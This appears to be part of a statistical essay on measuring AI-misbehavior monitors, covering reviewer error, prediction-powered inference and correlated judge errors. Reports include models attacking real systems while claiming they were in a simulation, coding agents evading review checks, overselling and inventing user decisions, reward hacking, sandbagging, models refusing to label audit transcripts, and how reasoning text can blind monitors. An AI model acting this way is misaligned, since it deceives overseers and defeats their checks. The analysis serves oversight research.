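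The items in the check should therefore come from the monitor's own flags. Benign items that the monitor flagged probably look more like misbehavior than ordinary traffic does, so reviewers will wrongly confirm more of them. An error rate measured on benign items that are easy to recognize would leave the corrected precision too high.

### Repeat review and adjudication

A second review can remove many labeling mistakes. Suppose two people review every flag and a third person, the adjudicator, decides when they disagree. If all three have the error rates above and make mistakes independently, together they recognize 97% of real cases and wrongly confirm 0.7% of benign ones. Reported precision falls from 13.5% to 10.4%, close to the true 10%. The adjudicator reads only about one flag in ten.

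Rechecking only the apparent cases in a random sample of traffic takes less work than rechecking the whole sample. At a base rate of 1 in a million, the first reviewer's 10,000 false cases would fall to about 100 after a second independent review and to about one after a third. But if each reviewer recognizes 90% of real cases, a real case would have only a 73% chance of surviving all three reviews. Rechecking only the apparent cases also can't recover a real case that the first reviewer dismissed.

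These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose 4% of benign flags look so much like misbehavior that every reviewer confirms them, and each reviewer confirms about 1% of the rest. Each reviewer still has an overall error rate of 5%, but the three together wrongly confirm 4% of benign flags, instead of the 0.7% expected if their mistakes were independent. Reported precision is then 13.3%, which is hardly more accurate than with one reviewer.

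Researchers can also use repeat labels to estimate error rates without an answer key. A method Dawid and Skene published in 1979 finds the error rates most consistent with the reviewers' pattern of agreement. With three reviewers, the seven unknowns are precision and two error rates for each reviewer. The eight possible combinations of yes and no provide seven independent frequencies, just enough to solve for the unknowns. The basic method assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent once the true label is known, so if every reviewer mistakes the same 4% of flags for misbehavior, it would count those flags as real cases.

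Adjudication is more useful if the adjudicator has extra evidence, such as server logs or an interview with the user. A third reviewer who reads only the same misleading transcript may repeat the mistake.

### Disagreement over definitions

Reviewers can disagree without either of them making a mistake. They may agree on everything an agent did but not on whether it was misbehavior, especially if the definition requires the act to be deliberate.

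Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems. In July 2026 it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models showed two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

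In one of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. When Anthropic inserted follow-up questions into the transcript, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that the model itself was authorized to access the system. When asked who had granted the authorization, it always answered that its actions were not permitted. A reviewer would probably count this as a real case when looking for agents that knowingly attack real companies, but might not when looking for agents that knowingly exceed their authority.

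METR has a similar problem labeling sandbagging. One of its labels covers agents that give up on a task with ample resources left, but METR cautions that a model can fit such a label for benign reasons.

When reviewers define misbehavior differently, adding more of them can make the resulting error harder to notice. Suppose 4 of 200 flags are clearly deliberate and another 16 are reckless but perhaps not deliberate. Precision is 2% under a narrow definition and 10% under a broad one. If 60% of reviewers prefer the broad definition and one randomly chosen reviewer reads each flag, the average estimate is 6.8%. A majority vote of a very large panel would almost always give 10%, or 2% if only 40% of reviewers preferred the broad definition. Either result would be highly repeatable, even though it depended on who was on the panel.

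Lee and colleagues assume that human reviewers agree or that a protocol has already settled their disagreements, so their interval leaves out the uncertainty those disagreements cause. Reviewers could record what the agent did separately from what it seemed to know, so that the monitor's owner can report precision under each definition of misbehavior.

### Prediction-powered inference

A model judge can label far more flags than people can, but its raw verdicts have the same bias as a reviewer's. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to use both kinds of label. In all of its applications, intervals that treated a model's predictions as true missed the correct value. The method has four steps:

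1. Have the judge label every flag, and calculate the share it calls real.
2. Choose a random subset of the flags and have people label them, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Calculate the judge's average error on the subset, which is its share of real cases minus the reviewers' share.
4. Subtract that average error from the judge's share for all flags.

If f_i is the judge's label for flag i and y_i is the human label, each 1 for real and 0 for benign, then

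precision ≈ (1 / N) × Σ f_i − (1 / n) × Σ (f_i − y_i)

The first sum covers all N flags, and the second covers the n flags with human labels. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, provided the human labels are correct and the n flags are a random sample of the N.

For example, suppose the judge calls 2,800 of 20,000 flags real, or 14%. People label 500 of the flags, with these results:

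| | Judge says real | Judge says benign |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer says real | 45 | 5 |
| Reviewer says benign | 30 | 420 |

On this subset, the judge labels 15% of the flags as misbehavior and the reviewers label 10%, so the judge's average error is 5 percentage points. The estimated precision is 14% − 5% = 9%. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the judge's errors divided by √500, or about 1.2 points. The human labels alone would give 10% with a standard error of 1.3 points. The judge's labels on 20,000 flags therefore add about as much information as 170 more human labels.

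A later version called PPI++ gets more from the same data by giving the judge less weight:

precision ≈ human share in the subset + λ × (judge's share of all flags − judge's share in the subset)

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. When the human-labeled subset is small compared with the pool, the best weight is the covariance between the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge labels. Here it is 0.59, which gives a precision estimate of 9.4% with a standard error just under 1 percentage point. Reaching that standard error with human labels alone would take about 980 of them instead of 500.

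In large samples, this gain is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true labels (0.70 in the example). *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, says that a better judge multiplies the value of human annotation but does not replace it.

### Which correction to use

The Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct a model judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference (PPI) has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for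 PPI++ and two equivalent or similar methods, and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. In some tests, intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true value.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it can remain correct when the human labels come from a different mix of real and benign items. Suppose a judge labels 90% of real cases and 5% of benign ones as real. In a month when precision is 10%, the judge labels 13.5% of flags as real, which is 3.5 points too high. If precision falls to 2% the next month, the judge labels 6.7% of flags as real. Subtracting the first month's error of 3.5 points gives 3.2%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 2%.

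That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change too. If the judge also starts accepting 7% of benign flags, Rogan–Gladen gives 4.3%. Fiedler's results suggest that such changes are common enough to worry about. Labeling a fresh random subset of each month's flags is safer because it leaves no shift to correct for, and PPI++ is then usually the better choice.

### Why the gain shrinks when real cases are rare

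With a judge that recognizes 90% of real cases and accepts 5% of benign ones, 100 human labels are worth the following numbers in large samples:

| True precision | With the original method | With the best weight |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 336 | 363 |
| 10% | 167 | 226 |
| 1% | 21 | 115 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 102 |

At a precision of 1%, the original method is about five times less efficient than ignoring the judge. Nearly all the judge's positive verdicts are mistakes, and estimating the number of mistakes is harder than estimating precision directly. The best weight avoids this loss by giving the judge's verdicts almost no influence, so it is barely more efficient than ignoring them.

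A judge that never accepts a benign flag would do much better, but missed cases still limit the gain. If real cases are rare and the judge misses a tenth of them, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most about ten.

The weight must also be estimated from the human labels, which may contain only one or two real cases. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that PPI++ can therefore do worse than human labels alone. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), or about 0.10 with 100 human labels. At a precision of 0.1%, the judge in the table has a correlation of 0.12, just above this threshold. But the rule is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels, and 100 flags would probably contain no real case.

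Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels both to choose the weight and to calculate the interval makes the interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the correlation was 0.81. They largely fixed this by choosing the weight with half the labels and estimating the error with the other half, then swapping the halves.

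A more serious failure occurs when the judge and the reviewers would disagree on only a few items, and none of them are in the subset that people label. Suppose a million items include 100 real cases, and the judge flags 80 of them and nothing else. If people label 5,000 random items, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of the 20 missed cases. The judge then looks perfect, and the original method gives a base rate of 80 in a million with a standard error of zero, even though, by the rule of three, the judge could be missing as many as 600 cases. In the other 10% of audits, the sample usually contains one missed case, and the estimate jumps to 280 in a million.

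*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in real data. It estimated the rate of fraud among 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled, the 95% intervals from two methods that sampled at random contained the true rate 92% of the time. The intervals from three methods that used a model to choose which transactions to label contained it only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time.

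The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so the model-guided methods rarely selected them. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without these cases underestimated both the fraud rate and its standard error. All three methods reserved half of their selection probability for uniform sampling, but with so few frauds this wasn't enough protection.

The correction may improve the estimate only slightly if the sample is already stratified by the judge's score. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combined the two approaches. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much each contributes, using human preferences between model answers and judgments of whether answers matched their cited evidence. After they divided the items into ten groups by score, the best fixed correction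 reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

They recommend starting with proportional sampling within the groups and a weighted average of the human labels. Their more elaborate scheme used pilot labels to decide where to sample, and it gave more accurate estimates than a scheme based on scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems. But its ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. All the outcomes they studied were more common than serious misbehavior, and proportional sampling hardly helps with outcomes that rare.

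### When the judge repeats the monitor's mistakes

A model judge used without human labels is most misleading when it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models wrongly accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of shared errors is

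p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If one of the two models is wrong on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and on up to 5% if the less accurate model makes all of the other's errors too.

The effect is larger for a monitor with a low false positive rate. The monitor from the first section raised 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, a precision of about 8%. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of the real cases and, like the monitor, wrongly accepts 1% of all benign items. If the judge's errors are independent of the monitor's, it confirms about 100 of the false flags, and the estimated precision is 8.4%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it confirms about 2,570, and the estimate is 31%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers, although their models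 judged factual claims and made errors much more often than this monitor.

As in capture-recapture, estimated recall is too high when the judge tends to miss the same cases as the monitor. If the judge recognizes 810 of the 900 real cases that the monitor caught but only 10 of the 100 it missed, estimated recall is 810 / 820, or about 99%, instead of 90%.

Using a judge from another company doesn't reliably solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more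 capable models made more similar errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, along with classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. Larger panels may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading model judges provided about as much information as two independent judges.

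Some shared errors can be found without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", when exactly one must be true. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on their rate of shared errors, because it misses cases where both accept only the false claim. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is independent of the monitor.

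Human labels for a random subset correct for errors that the judge shares with the monitor, because prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error, whatever caused it. But the human reviewers may make the same errors, particularly if they see the monitor's explanation before they decide.

An AI agent's own reasoning can mislead all the human reviewers and model judges at once. In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, would have caught its most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and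 results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

A judge that reads the same reasoning could dismiss the transcript for the same reason, so even a random sample of all traffic might not reveal the miss. The same problem could affect Anthropic's much larger transcript scan, which used Claude as the second-stage reviewer, although that scan found the known incidents again.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss misbehavior. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was causing. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. METR likewise found that access to reasoning was important for detecting sandbagging, which often leaves no trace in an agent's output. Reviewers could therefore label each sampled transcript first from the actions alone and then with the reasoning included, and send it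 to an adjudicator if the two labels differ.

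## What deployed monitors have shown

Published results from deployed monitors rarely include all the numbers needed to estimate precision. A company may report the number of flags but not how many were correct, or the number of confirmed cases but not how many flags people read to find them.

### One known run in 69 million

Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts is the largest of these exercises. It included all of the Frontier Red Team's transcripts, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, reinforcement-learning environments and subagent logs. This is mostly testing and training material, so the results don't carry over to customers' conversations.

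The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. The seven known runs amount to 1 in 69 million of all transcripts and 1 in 1.3 million of those flagged. The flag rate comes from an exact count, but the other two rates are minimums because they leave out any runs the scan missed. They also leave out milder cases, since Anthropic reported only that it found no others of similar or worse severity.

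Anthropic's summary of the scan doesn't give the number of transcripts that Claude, the second-stage reviewer, escalated, so the combined precision of the two stages can't be calculated from it. Precision was 1% if the seven real cases were among 700 escalated transcripts, and 0.01% if they were among 70,000.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence about recall. But four of the seven runs involved attacked the same target in the same evaluation, so they are closer to one test than four. If each incident counts once, the exact 95% interval for recall is 40% to 100%. Even that overstates the evidence, because one outside partner had built all the evaluations involved, and Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it designed the scan.

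Reviewers could look for missed cases by reading a random sample of the 472 million unflagged transcripts, as in an elusion test. If they read a million and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow up to about 1,400 missed runs, 200 times the seven already found. To show that the first stage missed fewer than seven, they would have to read about 164 million transcripts and find none. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in, or around $300 each. Those transcripts were unusually long, but even at $3 each, analyzing 164 million would cost nearly $500 million.

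A better reason to trust the first stage is that an agent can hardly break into another company's systems without using a network address, which should appear in the transcript. This holds only if the transcript is complete, and only for this kind of misbehavior. An agent that sabotages its own task may never use a web address, so the scan can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Claude's review of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts is probably the less reliable step, since the reasoning that led one of Anthropic's monitors to treat an attack as simulated could have led Claude to do the same. The review is also much easier to check. If careful reviewers read a million of the transcripts Claude dismissed and found no real cases, they could conclude that Claude had missed at most about 26.

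### A complete reading of an incomplete list

Anthropic's first scan, reported in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three of the four incidents. Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, from January.

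A larger sample would not have helped. The scan covered its whole list, so it had no sampling error, but it could not find transcripts that were missing from the list. A confidence interval applies only to the list the sample came from. The best check on a list is to compile it again by a different method and look for items that appear in only one version. Anthropic did roughly this by accident.

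The two scans also give different base rates. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the 141,000 transcripts. That is nearly 3,000 times the rate in the larger scan, because most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations where a break-in was much less likely. A developer who used the larger scan's rate of 1 in 69 million to estimate a monitor's precision on security tests with accidental internet access would get a figure thousands of times too low.

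The commentator Zvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's routine monitoring didn't alert it to these incidents. The company found them in a retrospective review, after similar events at OpenAI. Anthropic has since run newer safeguards on the three incidents it studied in depth. Its cyber misuse classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two. With only three incidents, the exact 95% intervals for recall are 29% to 100% and 9% to 99%, respectively. These tests can't measure false alarms, because every transcript was a real case.

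### No misuse in 62 flags

In another failure of coverage, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to the company's August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people used the platforms in that time and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers had no flags to read.

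Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though they identified a handful of conversations with information that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

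Staff read all 62 flags and found no real cases, so if their judgments were right, precision for that group was zero. For future flags, the 95% upper bound on precision is 1 − 0.05^(1/62), or about 4.7%, if the same scan runs on similar traffic and the 62 flags were independent. If the 62 flags came from only 20 contractors, and each contractor's flags were all alike, the bound would be about 14%.

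The definition of a real case matters even more here. If the handful of dual-use conversations was five and they counted as real cases, precision would be 8%. Red-teamers deliberately ask for dangerous material to test a model, so most of their 378 transcripts probably did contain harmful biological content. Flags on those transcripts would be correct if the monitor was meant to detect harmful content, but false positives if it was meant to detect malicious intent. Precision for the 440 flags from outside Anthropic's own teams could be over 80% or close to zero, depending on which definition the owner chose.

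Nobody measured recall. Even if reviewers read 10,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, the 133 million could still include about 40,000 harmful ones. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument is reasonable but doesn't depend on the 62 flags.

The company also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. Its February risk report did not cover the feedback platforms. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

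Counting flags might have revealed the failed classifiers much earlier. The later scan's 1,197 flags average about 25 a week, so a working monitor of similar sensitivity would have been very unlikely to go a month without any. Sending planted cases through the platform would have exposed the problem even sooner.

### Severe misbehavior in coding sessions

Some kinds of misbehavior are common enough to measure directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organization Transluce. Some sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang used a model judge to look for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

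| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A case counted as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one example, an agent removed the rules requiring a review before code could be merged into the main codebase, merged its code, and then put the rules back. In another, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions the agent had asked the user, and the agent invented the user's decisions and recorded them as fact.

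Zhang built the judge in several stages. Claude Fable expanded a short description of each behavior into a detailed rubric, which people then corrected. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, checked cases it marked as severe, and compared its results with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. People used the disagreements to improve the rubric. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

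This procedure should reduce false positives, but Zhang doesn't report the judge's error rates. At a rate of 1.9%, 100 random sessions contain only about two severe cases, so checking them is useful for improving a rubric but not for estimating its precision. If the judge caught 90% of severe cases and wrongly marked 1% of other sessions as severe, the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower the estimated rate from 1.9% to about 1.0%, and only about half of the judge's severe verdicts would be correct.

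Transluce's own sessions suggest that the judge did better than that. Its rate of 0.0% there means it found severe evasion in at most one of 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate on that traffic is probably below 0.13%. At a rate of 0.13%, about six of the roughly 95 verdicts in SWE-chat would be false, for a precision above 90%. But SWE-chat may contain more harmless sessions that resemble evasion, which would lower the precision.

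The difference between the collections is far too large to be chance. Zhang doesn't explain it directly, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that one user accounted for almost half the severe evasion cases, perhaps because that user's sessions contained explicit code-review rules. If those sessions were a small part of SWE-chat, the rate for everyone else was about 1%. An ordinary confidence interval, about 1.6% to 2.3%, assumes the sessions are independent, so it is too narrow for predicting the rate among other users.

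Many sessions also had no review process to evade. Suppose each session has at most one review, and agents evade 2% of the reviews they face. If 80% of sessions in one collection have a review but only 10% in the other do, the rates per session will be 1.6% and 0.2%, even though the agents behave identically. Missing reviews can't fully explain the difference between the collections, because overselling doesn't require a review process and its rate also differed greatly. Differences in users, tasks and models may all have contributed. Each model appeared in a different, non-random set of sessions, so Zhang warns against using the data to compare models.

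The true rates could also be higher than the judge's estimates. It was instructed to call a case severe only with strong evidence, and Zhang found that misleading omissions were harder to detect than false statements. Proving that an agent skipped a required step can require checking the entire transcript.

### AI auditors and false alarms

Hall and Thompson retested the approach in METR's *MALT* (2025), the labelled set of agent transcripts, using two of the models METR had used and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every model caught an agent that had rewritten its own scoring function so that any answer would pass. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, so the study could not measure their performance.

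Hall and Thompson concluded that these auditors can't feasibly catch nearly every case without producing too many false alarms, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. If catching nearly every case means catching 98%, the likelihood ratio is about 20. Precision would then be about 28% at the 1.9% rate of severe evasion in SWE-chat, and about 0.08% at a rate of 1 in 23,500.

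The second conclusion is harder to accept for rare misbehavior, because the estimated base rate depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the base rate is 1 in 23,500, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate is more than twice the base rate itself.

According to Hall and Thompson, METR described the AI analysts it used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in as often unreliable and warned that they may have made errors it didn't catch. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to accept an agent's own account of events uncritically. Errors like these are likely to recur across many transcripts, so running the same model again wouldn't average them out.

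### Misuse classifiers and missing denominators

Companies also publish figures for the misuse classifiers they run on customers' traffic, but often leave out the number of flags. Anthropic submitted 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material.

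The classifier's precision can't be calculated from the 2,018 reports without knowing how many flags it raised. If every report was correct, precision was about 50% with 4,000 flags and about 1% with 200,000. The figures also don't show how much new material the classifier missed. An increase in reports could result from more abuse, better detection, a lower threshold or more traffic.

Anthropic has disclosed that monitoring of its own agents produces about 100,000 flags a week, but people read only about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which filters help to select. Because those 50 aren't a random sample, finding no real cases among them would not justify applying the usual upper bound of 5.8% on precision to all the flags. If several were real, their share of the 50 would probably overstate the precision of the remaining flags.

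Reviewers can also reject correct flags. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), which covers Anthropic's recent security measures, reports that over a tenth of the material in a production training mix was suspect, for example because it allowed reward hacking or was misconfigured. People had sometimes rejected correct automated warnings, so defective training environments stayed in use. If half the flags are correct and reviewers reject a fifth of the correct ones, measured precision is 40% instead of 50%. When precision is very low, wrongly confirmed flags usually distort the measurement more than wrongly rejected ones.

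### Field results and test-set projections

The field results differ from the test results partly because deployed monitors often use much stricter thresholds. At the 5% false-positive rate used by both METR and Hall and Thompson, a monitor would raise about 6.7 million false alarms on 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's scan flagged 1,197 transcripts, or roughly one for every 111,000 exchanges. The comparison is rough because one transcript can contain many exchanges, but the false-positive rate was clearly thousands of times lower.

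A developer who projected the workload from the 5% figure would therefore have greatly overestimated it. But the low flag rate doesn't show that the scan was better than the monitors in the tests, because a very strict scan can miss almost all misbehavior.

The field results add least to what is known about recall. The tests measured it on many labelled examples, while Anthropic's scan and retrospective checks involved at most four known incidents. Those incidents were real, which is a major advantage over planted cases, but they may be easier to detect than any that remain unknown.

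Tests can also give a very misleading base rate. When Anthropic recreated a security test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic designed this situation to provoke the behavior, so these rates don't estimate the overall rate in real security tests, which was 1 in 23,500. That overall rate would also be a poor predictor of behavior in another test with the same conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing did not reveal misalignment this severe, and says that building evaluations representative of real use is still an open research problem.

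The US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded in *NIST AI 800-4*, published in March 2026, that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI were still immature. In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Its best guess was that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
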